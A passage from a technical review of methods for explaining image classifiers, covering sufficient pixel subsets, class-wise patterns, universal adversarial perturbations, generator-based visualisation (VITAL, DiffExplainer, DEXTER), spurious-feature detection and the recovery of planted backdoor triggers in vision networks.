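In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) provide evidence that networks use the borders of photographs. For each picture, they searched for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence above a threshold when the average colour replaces all the other pixels. In a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the subsets for an Inception v3 network clustered along the borders. On average, about 9% of the pixels were enough for 90% confidence. The subset for a picture of a pizza lay mostly on the rim of the plate and the table,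 and the subset for a picture of a giant panda included bamboo.

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only these pixels. An Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture was 71.4% accurate on test pictures reduced in the same way. The original network was about 77.5% accurate on full pictures. They conclude that the sparse pixels carry real statistical signals that generalise to new pictures. If so, a network that relies on strange-looking pixels near the border may have learned a pattern that holds for new pictures.

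The conclusion is probably too strong, because a trained network chose which pixels to keep. It chose them separately for each picture to preserve the class it had predicted, so the positions of the remaining pixels could reveal that prediction. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. A ResNet18 trained on 5% of the pixels, chosen this way, reached 95.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 95.2% of networks trained on full pictures. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, accuracy was 51.3%. Random positions can't reveal a prediction, so the 51.3% result is safer evidence that a few scattered pixels contain a good deal of information about the class.

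The search method also affects where the pixels appear. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues tried an exhaustive search and the faster gradient-based one they used for ImageNet. The gradient-based search found subsets with many pixels near the edges. Carter and colleagues attribute the difference to the searches finding different, equally sufficient subsets. A cluster of pixels in the corners is therefore weak evidence that the network relies more on corners.

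Something similar could happen with a learned canvas. If the loss stays the same, its gradient with respect to a canvas pixel is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{c,i}} = -m_i\,\frac{\partial \log P_y}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}.$$

When a mask value reaches zero, the canvas pixel beneath it stops changing. A pixel that is useful early on gets a larger mask value, so it changes faster and becomes even more useful. The pattern's final position may therefore partly reflect a small early advantage. Runs from different starting points would show how large this effect is.

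### Padding at the edges

The network's design is another possible reason for the corners. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and at the border, part of each filter extends past the edge. Designers usually fill this gap by surrounding the image with zeros, called padding.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, examined where adversarial attacks change pictures most. They attacked ResNet-20 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and averaged the changes that altered the prediction. When the attack could change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the changes were spread fairly evenly except at the border, where one gradient-based attack changed the outermost pixels more than the rest and an attack based on random squares changed them less. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change,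 most of the change fell in the centre.

Gavrikov and Keuper attribute the anomalies to padding because they appear where the filters overlap the padded area. Padding is therefore a serious alternative to poorly learned corners as an explanation, but their experiments are only loosely comparable, because the images were only 32 pixels wide, each had its own perturbation, and none of the attacks searched for a small set of pixels. The attacks also show that an optimiser can concentrate its changes at an image's border or keep them away from it, depending on the constraint.

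Geometry might also make corners a good place for a pattern that has to work on many pictures. A unit in a middle layer might, for example, respond to a square of 49 by 49 pixels. If the square lies inside the picture, a pattern has to cover all 2,401 pixels to keep the photograph from affecting the unit. If the square is centred on a corner pixel, only 25 by 25 pixels, or 625, lie inside the picture, and the rest is padding that is the same for every photograph. With about 2,500 pixels, a pattern could fully control one such unit in the middle or one in each of the four corners. ResNet-50 then averages its final features over a 7 by 7 grid of positions, so a corner position counts as much towards the class score as a central one.

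The calculation shows only that corners offer an advantage. The centre offers one too, because a pattern placed there hides part of the original object. A simple first test would be to move the learned pattern to the centre and measure its predictive power again. If the power drops sharply, the pattern depends on its position, and repeating the search on a network that treats borders differently would help show whether padding is responsible.

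The missing shapes are easier to explain. "Region" could also mean a part of the space of all possible images that is far from any training picture, where the network's output is largely unconstrained. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) says that unconstrained optimisation quickly moves away from the kind of input the network was trained on, and the network's behaviour becomes unpredictable. This version of Zhao and colleagues' reading is more plausible, but it would apply to almost any image optimised for a class score without an image prior, including the static from plain activation maximisation. The experiment shows what happens without a photographic canvas, but not that only such a canvas could have prevented it.

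### Universal adversarial perturbations

Zhao and colleagues compare their patterns with universal adversarial perturbations and with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a single image that contributed most to a prediction. They distinguish their method from earlier class-wise visualisations in their abstract, but none of their experiments compares a class-wise pattern with an activation-maximisation image from the same network. The learned canvas is only a partial substitute because it differs in several ways at once.

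| Method | What the optimiser chooses | Main limit | What it tries to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise pattern | Which canvas pixels to copy | Number of pixels | Target probability on pictures of other classes |
| Learned canvas | Which pixels to copy and their values | Number of pixels | The same |
| Targeted universal perturbation | A change to any pixel | Size of the change | Number of pictures assigned to the target class |
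| Activation maximisation | All pixels of one image | Norm penalty or image prior | Class score of that image |

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that makes a network misclassify many different pictures. In the targeted form, they all have to end up in one chosen class. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines it as a change $\delta$ such that

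$$N(x+\delta) = y_t, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

for the pictures $x$ in a sufficiently large set, where $N(x+\delta)$ is the network's prediction, $y_t$ is the target class and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The definition also allows other limits, such as a small patch that replaces part of the picture. By that standard, any class-wise pattern that works on enough pictures is itself a universal perturbation, whether its pixels come from a photograph or from the optimiser. A fixed canvas only restricts the pixel values that the search can use.

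Zhao and colleagues argue that universal perturbations explore space the network has not learned, while their own method finds pixels in space it has learned well. The results of Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, only partly support this. They found that the effect of targeted universal perturbations is concentrated in meaningful local regions, and that these perturbations still work after being shifted. In both respects, they fit human perception better than ordinary adversarial perturbations do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they exploit arbitrary blind spots. Given these properties, a pattern tied to the corners would also be unusual.

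However, Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations contain much less signal for generalisation than ordinary ones. Researchers usually test this by adding perturbations to training pictures, labelling the pictures with the target class and checking whether a new network trained on them can classify normal pictures. By this measure, a new network learns relatively little about the classes from universal perturbations, which is closer to what Zhao and colleagues claim. Running the same test on photographic and learned-canvas patterns would test their claim directly.

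Freely optimised perturbations can also look like their class. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) reports local textures that differ between classes, such as shield-like ones for "shield". The published examples were chosen because people could understand them, so they don't show how common this is. When the method made the textures too small, they became unreadable and stopped making the attack stronger. This may be relevant to the learned canvas, where 5% of the pixels leave little room for a texture to repeat.

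*Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) presents a method that generates pictures to visualise what a network responds to. These pictures also work as perturbations when added to photographs, so the same image can serve both to explain a class and to change a prediction. It is still unclear how often this holds for images made by activation maximisation of a class score, but it would be easy to check by pasting 5% of such an image onto pictures of other classes and measuring its predictive power.

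### Adversarially trained networks

Zhao and colleagues examined adversarially trained networks as well as ordinary networks and ones with a planted backdoor trigger. Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly classify pictures with small changes designed to fool it. The patterns from adversarially trained networks show simpler shapes. This agrees with earlier findings, summarised by Gavrikov and Keuper, that such training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

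Simpler shapes don't necessarily mean that the network now recognises objects as people do. Carter and colleagues searched an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for sufficient subsets and still found small sets of pixels that looked meaningless. Both results can hold because their search was for pixels that suffice in one picture against a blank background, and those pixels can be peculiar to that picture. A class-wise pattern has to work on many pictures that contain competing objects, which should favour larger and more stable features.

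Adversarial training also protects against only a narrow range of changes. A common version, which Gavrikov and Keuper used, allows each pixel to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 3% of the range. A class-wise pattern changes only a few pixels but can turn them from black to white, so a model trained to resist the small changes may not resist the pattern.

Adversarial training could also help explain why the learned canvas's pixels are in the corners. In Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments, it removed most of the border anomalies for attacks with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. If the canvas exploits the same weakness, its pixels should move away from the corners when the search runs on an adversarially trained network.

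### Related methods since 2024

Research from 2024 and 2025 has focused more on related ideas than on combining a mask with a canvas. *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (2024) is the closest in purpose. It trains a generative model to split each picture into two codes, one for features associated with the class and one for everything individual to the picture. Changing the class code while keeping the individual code produces a realistic new picture that the classifier may assign to another class. This method can represent changes that no fixed set of pixels could, such as a change in the shape of an organ in a medical scan. But, as with Augustin and colleagues' edited photographs, some of the differences may come from the generator rather than the classifier.

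Other researchers also use masks, but to explain single images. *Input Mask Optimization* hides every part of an input that the model does not use as evidence for the class, and applies the idea to text as well as images. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) searches for sufficient pixels without access to the network's weights or gradients. It adds the stricter requirement that the selected pixels should give the same score as the original image. A similar rule could be used for class-wise patterns. The current loss always rewards higher confidence, so a pattern can make the network more confident in "bee" than any photograph of a bee does. Stopping at the confidence of a typical class member would remove the reward for exceeding it, though it would not make the chosen pixels typical.

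## Activation maximisation constrained to look like real images

Penalties on pixels and frequencies discourage static, but they contain almost no information about what photographs show. To get recognisable class pictures, researchers have also given the optimiser averages of a network's responses to its training pictures, actual photographs of the class, or a second network that produces realistic images. These additions usually make the picture easier to recognise, but they also make it harder to tell why something is in the picture, because it may come from them rather than from the classifier.

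### Averages stored in the network

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues published DeepInversion in 2020. Its information about real images comes from the classifier itself. Many convolutional networks have batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel (the responses of one filter across the picture) using a mean and a variance. The network keeps running averages of both during training, and they remain in the finished network. DeepInversion penalises departures from them:

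$$R_{\text{stats}}(X) = \sum_l \Big( \|\mu_l(X) - \hat\mu_l\|_2 + \|\sigma^2_l(X) - \hat\sigma^2_l\|_2 \Big).$$

Here $X$ is a batch of optimised images, $\mu_l(X)$ and $\sigma^2_l(X)$ are the channel means and variances in layer $l$ over this batch, and $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma^2_l$ are the stored values. The optimiser lowers this penalty while raising the network's output for the target class.

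The stored values are averages over the training pictures of all classes. Suppose petals cover 20% of the average training picture but 80% of the average bee photograph. If a single bee image matches the stored mean, petals cover only 20% of it, too little for a typical bee photograph. A batch of four images can match the mean with petals covering 80% of the bee image, as long as the other three have none.

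This may explain why the batch size matters so much. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran DeepInversion on a ResNet50 and used CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, to classify the results. CLIP gave the correct class for 29.9% of the images made in batches of 64, but for only 4.7% of those made one at a time. The ResNet50 assigned every image to its intended class in both cases, so its own predictions did not reveal the difference.

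Vision transformers usually have no batch-normalisation layers, so they have no stored averages for DeepInversion to match.

### Photographs of the class

VITAL, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, uses photographs instead of the stored averages. To make a class picture, it runs 50 random training photographs of the class through the network. In several layers, it sorts each channel's responses from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists across the photographs. The optimiser then changes the synthetic image so that each channel's sorted responses approach the averaged list, position by position.

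Suppose a channel responds to petals and has only four positions. Two photographs give the sorted responses (0, 0, 1, 7) and (0, 2, 3, 5), which average to (0, 1, 2, 6). The synthetic image is covered in petals and has the responses (5, 8, 6, 7). Matching by rank gives the targets (0, 6, 1, 2), and the mean squared difference is 19.75. The optimiser lowers all four responses, but the highest one much less than the others. If petals raised the class score, plain activation maximisation would raise all four. Sort-matching therefore removes the repeated petals or eyes that are common in optimised images.

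Sorting discards the positions of the responses, so an image can have the right amount of ear, eye and fur in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues attribute the unrealistic structure of some of their images, such as one of a Persian cat, to this loss of local detail.

The class score does not appear in VITAL's objective, and the effect is clear in the probabilities the ResNet50 gives to pictures of a tiger:

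| Picture | Probability of "tiger" | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 86.3% | tiger cat, 13.6% |
| VITAL | 86.1% | tiger cat, 13.8% |
| DeepInversion | 99.8% | tiger cat, 0.1% |
| MACO | 57.5% | apiary, 16.2% |

The VITAL image even reproduces the network's usual uncertainty about the tiger cat class. VITAL's dog images also fall near the middle of their breeds' clusters in the network's feature space, whereas Linear Gradient Matching's distilled images tended to lie at the edge. So VITAL shows a typical member of the class, as represented by the network's features.

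But VITAL doesn't show how the classifier uses the features in its pictures. The standard version matches only the layers below the class score, so the final weights for "bee" don't affect the bee picture. If someone changed these weights so that petals no longer counted towards "bee", VITAL would still produce the same picture with petals.

Görgün and colleagues also tried a version that does depend on these weights. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a class score back through the network and assigns each earlier response a share. The optimiser then matches responses multiplied by their relevance. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the new picture emphasised the cap and the colour of the spores, and the stem largely disappeared. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between a picture people understand and one faithful to the model's reasoning. The main results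 for class pictures use the version without relevance.

Those results are very good if the aim is recognition. CLIP recognised 66.6% of VITAL's images for the ResNet50, close to the 69.1% for real photographs and far above the 12.9% for MACO. In a separate test, 42 participants used the images to predict how covering part of a photograph would change the network's response. For class scores, they were right every time with VITAL and DeepInversion, and 92.9% of the time with MACO. If each participant gave one answer per method, that gap is only three answers, so VITAL's large lead in recognisability produced only a small advantage in prediction.

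Another experiment shows how much of the generated images' content comes from the reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues kept the ResNet50 unchanged and added pictures from outside the class to the reference set. With 5, 10 and 20 such pictures, CLIP's accuracy on the generated images fell to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while the ResNet50 still assigned at least 99.8% of them to the intended class. The change in the images was again not visible in the classifier's predictions.

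### Searching the inputs of a generator

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used one for activation maximisation in 2016. Instead of adjusting pixels, the optimiser adjusts the generator's input:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; S_c(G(z)) - \lambda \|z\|^2.$$

The gradient passes from the class score to the pixels and then through the generator to $z$. A pixel change that would raise the class score can appear in the image only if the generator can produce it.

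In an extreme case, the generator alone determines the best picture. Suppose a generator was trained only on typical bee photographs and always draws eight times as much petal as stripe, $G(z) = (s, p) = (z, 8z)$. The toy classifier's bee score is then $8z + 3 \times 8z = 32z$, which is highest when the frame is filled with 11% stripes and 89% petals. A classifier that ignores petals has a score of $8z$, which is highest for the same picture, so the petals don't show which of the two classifiers was used.

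In *DiffExplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that the 2016 method may hide a classifier's bias, because its generator can only produce images like those it learned from. For the class "bee", it drew bees, while their own method drew flowers for the same classifier.

### The adjustable word in DiffExplainer

DiffExplainer uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A text prompt steers each step. The prompt's words enter a text encoder as vectors, and the encoder turns them into the numbers that guide the model. DiffExplainer replaces a word with an adjustable vector and changes only that vector. In the simplest version, the prompt contains only this vector and the markers for the prompt's beginning and end.

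1. Pass the prompt through the text encoder.
2. Draw new random noise and let the diffusion model turn it into an image.
3. Run the image through the classifier and compute the loss, which is low when the target class has a high probability.
4. Back-propagate through the classifier, the diffusion model and the text encoder to the adjustable vector, and move it a small step.

If $\tau$ is the text encoder and $t$ the prompt with its adjustable vector, the objective is

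$$t^* = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log P_c\big(G(z, \tau(t))\big)\big].$$

Averaging over the noise $z$ lets one vector produce many different pictures for the class. If the noise image were fixed, the vector would adapt to it and stop working for others, so the optimisation uses new noise at every step. Back-propagating through hundreds of denoising steps would take too much computation, so Pennisi and colleagues used a faster version of the diffusion model that needs fewer than ten.

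The objective uses the class probability instead of the class score. Olah and colleagues considered this reasonable with a very strong image prior, and a diffusion model is one.

Pennisi and colleagues tested three classifiers. They used CaffeNet, an older ImageNet network, to compare their pictures with those from Yosinski and colleagues, from Mahendran and Vedaldi, and from the 2016 generator. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for most of the other experiments. The third classifier was a ResNet-50 that they trained to estimate ages from faces.

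The DiffExplainer researchers compared the two methods' pictures for CaffeNet by eye and found their own clearer. For "ostrich", DiffExplainer emphasised the legs, while the 2016 method drew whole ostriches. The cases where the pictures lacked the named object are more useful. For "dog sled", the pictures showed dogs, snow and trees but no sled. For "flagpole", they showed the American flag. During the search for "bee", the vector being optimised moved towards the one for "flower", and the diffusion model drew flowers. For the same class, a variant that has to choose a real word produced the description "a picture of flower cluster" when applied to the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

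The flowers are fairly convincing evidence that the classifier's bee prediction depends on flowers. The prompt mentioned neither bees nor flowers, and a modern diffusion model can draw a bee, so the classifier must have guided the search towards flowers. Augustin and colleagues also found flowers, using a different generator. But this doesn't show that the classifier gives a flower a higher bee probability than it gives a bee. Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that the search depends on its random start and can get stuck, so flowers may have been the first good solution it reached. They could check this by prompting the diffusion model for bees and comparing the classifier's probabilities for the two sets of images.

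In the experiment with faces, Pennisi and colleagues deliberately biased the training pictures so that each age range had a single ethnicity, such as East Asian for people aged 20 to 29 and Latino-Hispanic for those aged 30 to 39. The generated faces showed the same ethnicities. A diffusion model has its own biases when generating faces, but they are unlikely to match six arbitrary pairings of age and ethnicity, so this result mostly reflects the classifier.

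### Ratings from 100 students

In the user study, 100 master's and doctoral students in computer science looked at real photographs in which a mask highlighted the parts that activated a feature of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Next to the photographs was an explanation image from either DiffExplainer or feature attack, an older method that changes a photograph's pixels to increase the feature's activation. The students rated how closely the explanation image resembled the highlighted parts, from 1 (no resemblance) to 5 (strong resemblance). DiffExplainer averaged 3.08 and feature attack 2.40, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 10.32).

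An average of 3.08 is still only about the middle of the scale. The study also measures resemblance to a region highlighted by an explanation method. If that method highlights a dog when the feature responds to the snow around it, a clear picture of a dog gets a better rating than a picture of snow.

Pennisi and colleagues also automated the search for spurious features. They generated images for the five most important features of each class and used a segmentation program to measure how much of each image the class object covered. If the object covered too little, they counted the feature as spurious. They compared the results with Salient ImageNet, in which people had labelled such features as core or spurious. For animals and other animate classes, agreement was above 80% when all five features had the same label. For classes with mixed labels, it was about 50%.

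They attribute the lower figure to the human labels, but the method may be doing no better than chance. They chose 15 classes for each possible number of spurious features from zero to five, so exactly half of the features in the mixed classes were spurious. If the figure counts individual features, random guessing would also give 50%. The method can apparently tell a biased class from an unbiased one, but there is little evidence that it can tell which features of a class are spurious. One reason may be that the objective for each feature also raises the probability of the class, so the same class-wide content can appear in all five images.

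### Real words in DEXTER

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), the successor to DiffExplainer, replaces the adjustable vector with readable words. It starts with a phrase such as "a picture of a" followed by one or more blanks. BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills the blanks, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed text. The optimiser adjusts a vector placed in front of BERT's input so that BERT produces words whose images the classifier assigns to the target class.

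The gradient has to pass from the classifier back through the image generator to BERT, and it was too weak by then for the search to work reliably. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore record the word with the best average result so far and also train BERT towards proposing that word. A vision-language model then describes 50 of the generated images, and a language model turns the descriptions into a report about the class.

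On Waterbirds, whose two classes have misleading backgrounds, the words for "land bird" were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and those for "water bird" were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". None of these words names a bird. By matching them to the training photographs with CLIP, Carnemolla and colleagues separated birds on their usual background from birds on the other one. A classifier they retrained with this grouping reached 90.5% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for the same retraining method with human group labels. This is good evidence that the words describe a real division in the photographs.

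They also tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes by generating 100 images per class and counting how many the classifier assigned to that class. The classes came from Salient ImageNet. Half had only core features among their top five, and the other half had only spurious ones.

| Prompt | Classes with core features | Classes with spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| The class name | 86.4% | 43.1% |
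| DEXTER's words | 87.9% | 63.0% |

For classes with core features, the optimised words barely improve on the class name. The search can even end at that name, as it did for "patio" after going through "courtyard" and "terrace". Ending there shows that the search works, but it also leaves the rest of the picture to Stable Diffusion. If chairs and potted plants appear around the patio, they may just reflect how Stable Diffusion draws patios.

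### Classifier or generator

Görgün and colleagues object that using a generator makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the classifier and which from the generator. Research on point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space, shows why a generator is hard to avoid. Tan (2022), in *Visualizing Global Explanations of Point Cloud DNNs*, found that activation maximisation without a generator moved a few individual points outwards and never formed an object. Penalties on differences between neighbours did not help, because the points have no fixed order and therefore no fixed neighbours.

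Starting from a real chair gave the clearest outlines, but Tan points out that they came from the chair, not the optimisation. Tan then trained a network to compress each object into 128 numbers and rebuild it, and searched over those numbers instead. The results looked like objects, but the more of the shape the generator supplies, the less that shape reveals about the classifier. Tan also warns against judging such results by their distance from real objects, because a generator that perfectly copied a real object would have a distance of zero and explain nothing about the model.

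A controlled comparison can separate the two sources for a particular detail.

1. Choose a detail, such as flowers, and decide in advance how to count it.
2. Generate many images for the class with the original classifier.
3. Replace the classifier with one that differs in a known way, for example one trained without the suspected shortcut. Keep the generator, the form of the prompt, the random seeds and the number of steps the same.
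4. Generate the same number of images and compare how often the detail appears.

If the difference is larger than the variation between random seeds, the classifier influences the detail. Suppose a generator can draw two scenes, a bee on a flower ($s = 0.1$, $p = 0.8$) and a close-up of a bee on a wall ($s = 0.3$, $p = 0$). The toy classifier gives them bee scores of 3.2 and 2.4, so the search ends at the flower. A classifier that ignores petals gives them scores of 0.8 and 2.4, so the search ends at the wall. The flower disappears when the classifier no longer depends on petals, but the generator still determines the flower's exact size when it appears.

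A detail that appears with both classifiers is harder to interpret. Both may depend on it, or the generator may add it regardless of the classifier. Changing the generator while keeping the same classifier helps to separate these cases, as does generating images from the class name without a classifier.

Carnemolla and colleagues come close to this check in an experiment with faces. They trained two classifiers to distinguish people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59. They trained one on balanced data and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. They used the same generator and report-writing procedure for both. The reports on the second classifier mentioned an emphasis on men in the younger group and a predominance of women in the older group. The reports on the balanced classifier found no such bias. Since the generator stayed the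 same, the gender difference between the reports probably comes from the classifiers.

The reports on the biased classifier also mentioned skin tone, idealised faces and, for the older group, youthful features. Nobody had planted these. With only one published report per class, it is unclear whether they come from the classifier, from Stable Diffusion or from the language model that wrote the report. People rated the reports about 4 out of 5 on average, but they already knew from the question whether the classifier was biased. A harder test would have been to show them unlabelled reports and ask which classifier each described.

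DEXTER compared four ImageNet classifiers. It labelled "jeep" as biased for an ordinary ResNet50 but not for an adversarially trained one, so this result depends on the classifier. It labelled "baseball player" as biased for all four. Carnemolla and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign of bias in the dataset, but a generator that always draws baseball players in a stadium could produce the same result.

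Their own tests for bias from the generator are less convincing. In one, they started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final prompts worked as well as before, with 76.8% of images assigned to the right class compared with 75.4%. So the search can recover from a bad start, but this is weak evidence about bias from the generator, because Stable Diffusion drew the images in both conditions.

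Another test added the most important visual cue from each report to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]". The average share of images assigned to the right class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. The share increased for 20 of the 30 classes, stayed the same for 7 and fell for 3. For "rifle", it fell by 17 percentage points with the cue "individuals in dark clothing". This test is better evidence, since a cue that doesn't affect the classifier should not help. But a cue can also change what the generator draws. With the class name alone, only 6% of the images for "space bar" and none of those for "puck" were assigned to the right class, compared with 57% and 79% with the cues. Stable Diffusion may have drawn the wrong kind of bar or puck until the cue supplied the context. Measuring the classifier's response before and after erasing the cue from the same picture would avoid this problem.

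### Confirming a shortcut on photographs

If a generated picture suggests that a classifier mistakes bird feeders for hummingbirds, the direct test is to collect photographs of feeders without hummingbirds and see how the classifier labels them, because photographs contain nothing from a generator. Neuhaus and colleagues built the dataset Spurious ImageNet from such photographs. Their procedure for finding the suspected features does not need a generator either.

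They start from the formula for the class score, in which each feature contributes $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$. For all training photographs of a class, they list these contributions and use principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the lists differ from one photograph to another. The class score then becomes a constant plus one contribution from each component,

$$f_k(x) = \text{const} + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x).$$

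For "hummingbird", one of these components responds to the feeder.

To see what a component represents, they run activation maximisation on $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, starting from a grey image and limiting the total change. They use an adversarially trained network because an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise. From the 128 components that vary most, they keep the ten whose images give the class the highest probability. Because the search maximises only the component and not the class probability, a high class probability suggests that the component may be enough to trigger the class.

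A person then looks at each picture, the five training photographs in which the component is most active, and maps of where it is active. The person marks the component as spurious if the picture mainly shows something other than the class object, the photographs consistently show that same thing, and the maps highlight it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 marked components and removed 15.

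These shortcuts are still only candidates. To confirm them, Neuhaus and colleagues used the components to find real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. The "hummingbird" labels for empty feeders come from this step, which also included networks that were not used in the search.

Some of these confirmations are stronger than others. ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so a classifier has to give a photograph of an empty feeder some wrong label, and "hummingbird" may be the closest. The error is more serious when bees sit on the feeder, because the correct label is available and the classifier still chooses "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish the first case, where a class extends to pictures that belong to no class, from the second, where two classes share a feature and the classifier assigns it to the class in which it is more common, as with the jets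 of water that appear with both fireboats and fountains.

The photographs were selected partly using the component, so they probably contain an especially clear form of the feature. They show that a feeder can trigger "hummingbird", but estimating how often it does would require a random sample of feeder photographs.

The same components can be used to make a second classifier for the generator check. Neuhaus and colleagues' method, SpuFix, subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive, and it needs no retraining. They also describe how to transfer the correction to other ImageNet classifiers. Someone could run DiffExplainer or DEXTER on a classifier with and without SpuFix and count the feeders in the pictures for "hummingbird". If feeders were just as common with SpuFix, they would more likely come from the generator, provided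 SpuFix had removed that classifier's dependence on them.

DiffExplainer's findings suggest testing the classifier on photographs of flags without poles, dogs in snow without a sled, and flowers without bees. A correct label would not rule out dependence on these features. ImageNet has a class for daisies, so a classifier may correctly label a photograph of daisies even if the petals also raise its bee score. The flowers would then not be harmful in Neuhaus and colleagues' sense, but they could still change the label when the photograph shows a blurred insect that might be a bee or a fly. Detecting this weaker dependence requires comparing the bee scores of photographs with and without flowers, as well as their labels.

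## Classifiers with a planted trigger

Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts an ordinary classifier uses. If a class picture for "hummingbird" contains no feeder, the classifier may not rely on feeders, or the method may have missed them. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut themselves. A backdoored classifier has learned to predict one class, the target class, whenever a picture contains a particular trigger, and it behaves almost normally otherwise. Because the researchers already know about this shortcut, they can check whether an explanation is right about the trigger.

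Researchers who plant a trigger in a classifier can check whether an explanation shows it, but they can't check the rest of the explanation in the same way, because anything else it shows may also be true of the classifier.

### Ten pixels on CIFAR-10

Zhao and colleagues applied their mask-and-canvas search to ResNet-50 networks that had learned a trigger on CIFAR-10. They limited the pattern to 1% of the image, about ten pixels, to test whether a network had learned a small but extremely predictive feature.

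For a network trained without data augmentation (random shifts, crops and mirror images of the training pictures), the recovered patterns were very close to the true trigger. With augmentation, the search still found the trigger, but with a changed shape and position. Augmentation moves the trigger around during training, so the network may have learned a slightly different trigger from the one the researchers planted, and the mismatch is not necessarily an error.

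The match is unlikely to be chance, since even a 3 by 3 pixel block has 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 picture. But a fixed canvas limits the pattern's colours. A white canvas, for instance, can reproduce only the white parts of a trigger. The pattern's shape and position are therefore better evidence than its colours.

Some of the patterns also contained trigger-like shapes in other places. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network learned similar shapes from ordinary pictures. Alternatively, it may respond to the trigger in several positions, because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. Pasting the real trigger at those positions would test this.

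To measure predictive power, they backdoored each of the ten classes separately and averaged the results. The recovered patterns were highly predictive on the backdoored networks. On a clean network, the best patterns of the same size had an average predictive power of only 2.8%, relative to the network's normal accuracy on each class, ranging from 1.0% for "frog" and "ship" to 4.7% for "cat". On a clean ImageNet network, 1% patterns had no predictive power for any of the 50 classes tested.

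The size limit matters a lot in a search for backdoors. When the ImageNet patterns could cover 3% of the image, their predictive power on the clean network was 78% for "ant" and 1% for "platypus". At that limit, someone could easily suspect a backdoor in the "ant" class.

Zhao and colleagues also tested patterns of various sizes on networks other than the ones that produced them. Patterns from clean networks always worked on backdoored ones, which makes sense because a backdoored network has also learned the ordinary classes. Patterns from backdoored networks did not work on clean ones, and this result is more convincing because the first shows that patterns can transfer between networks. A small pattern that is highly predictive on one network but fails on a clean one is therefore good evidence of a planted trigger, though the check requires a clean network.

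### Neural Cleanse and partial triggers

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) recovers triggers without a fixed canvas. For each class, it searches for a small mask and colours to fill it that make the network assign other pictures to that class. A class that needs a much smaller change than the others may be the target of a planted trigger.

The toy classifier shows why this can work. Suppose its bee score includes a planted response to a sticker that covers a share $t$ of the frame:

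$$S_{\text{bee}} = 8s + 3p + \min(400t,\, 4).$$

A car that covers half the frame has a car score of 1.0. If the additions don't hide the car, changing the classification to "bee" takes a sticker that covers just over 0.25% of the frame, while changing it to "hummingbird" takes a hummingbird's body that covers over 12.5%. The bee class stands out because it needs only one-fiftieth of the area.

Neural Cleanse uses nearly the same objective as Zhao and colleagues' learned canvas, which they considered biased towards poorly learned regions. The freedom to reach such regions could help with a backdoor, because a trigger need not resemble anything in a clean photograph. Zhao and colleagues report learned canvases only for clean networks, so there is no direct comparison of learned and fixed canvases on the same backdoored network.

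A recovered trigger can also be smaller than the planted one and still be faithful. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a search within individual pictures for a small set of pixels that preserved the network's output when noise replaced the others. The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with eleven kinds of trigger. The remaining pixels showed much of the object in clean pictures but were few or faint in pictures with a trigger, even though eight of the triggers covered the entire image.

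Huang and colleagues then trained new networks with only the selected parts of these eight triggers, which covered about 40% of the image. The full triggers still worked about as well on the new networks. This shows that part of a trigger is enough to teach the association. It is less direct evidence that the original networks ignored the rest of the trigger. Showing that would require testing the reduced triggers on the original networks. Still, the result is a good reason not to mark an explanation wrong just because it omits some of the planted pixels.

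### Triggers in the data or in the model

There is much less evidence for representation sets. The abstract of the ICLR workshop talk mentions triggers but gives no recovery rate, and it does not specify whether the images were optimised on data that contained the triggers.

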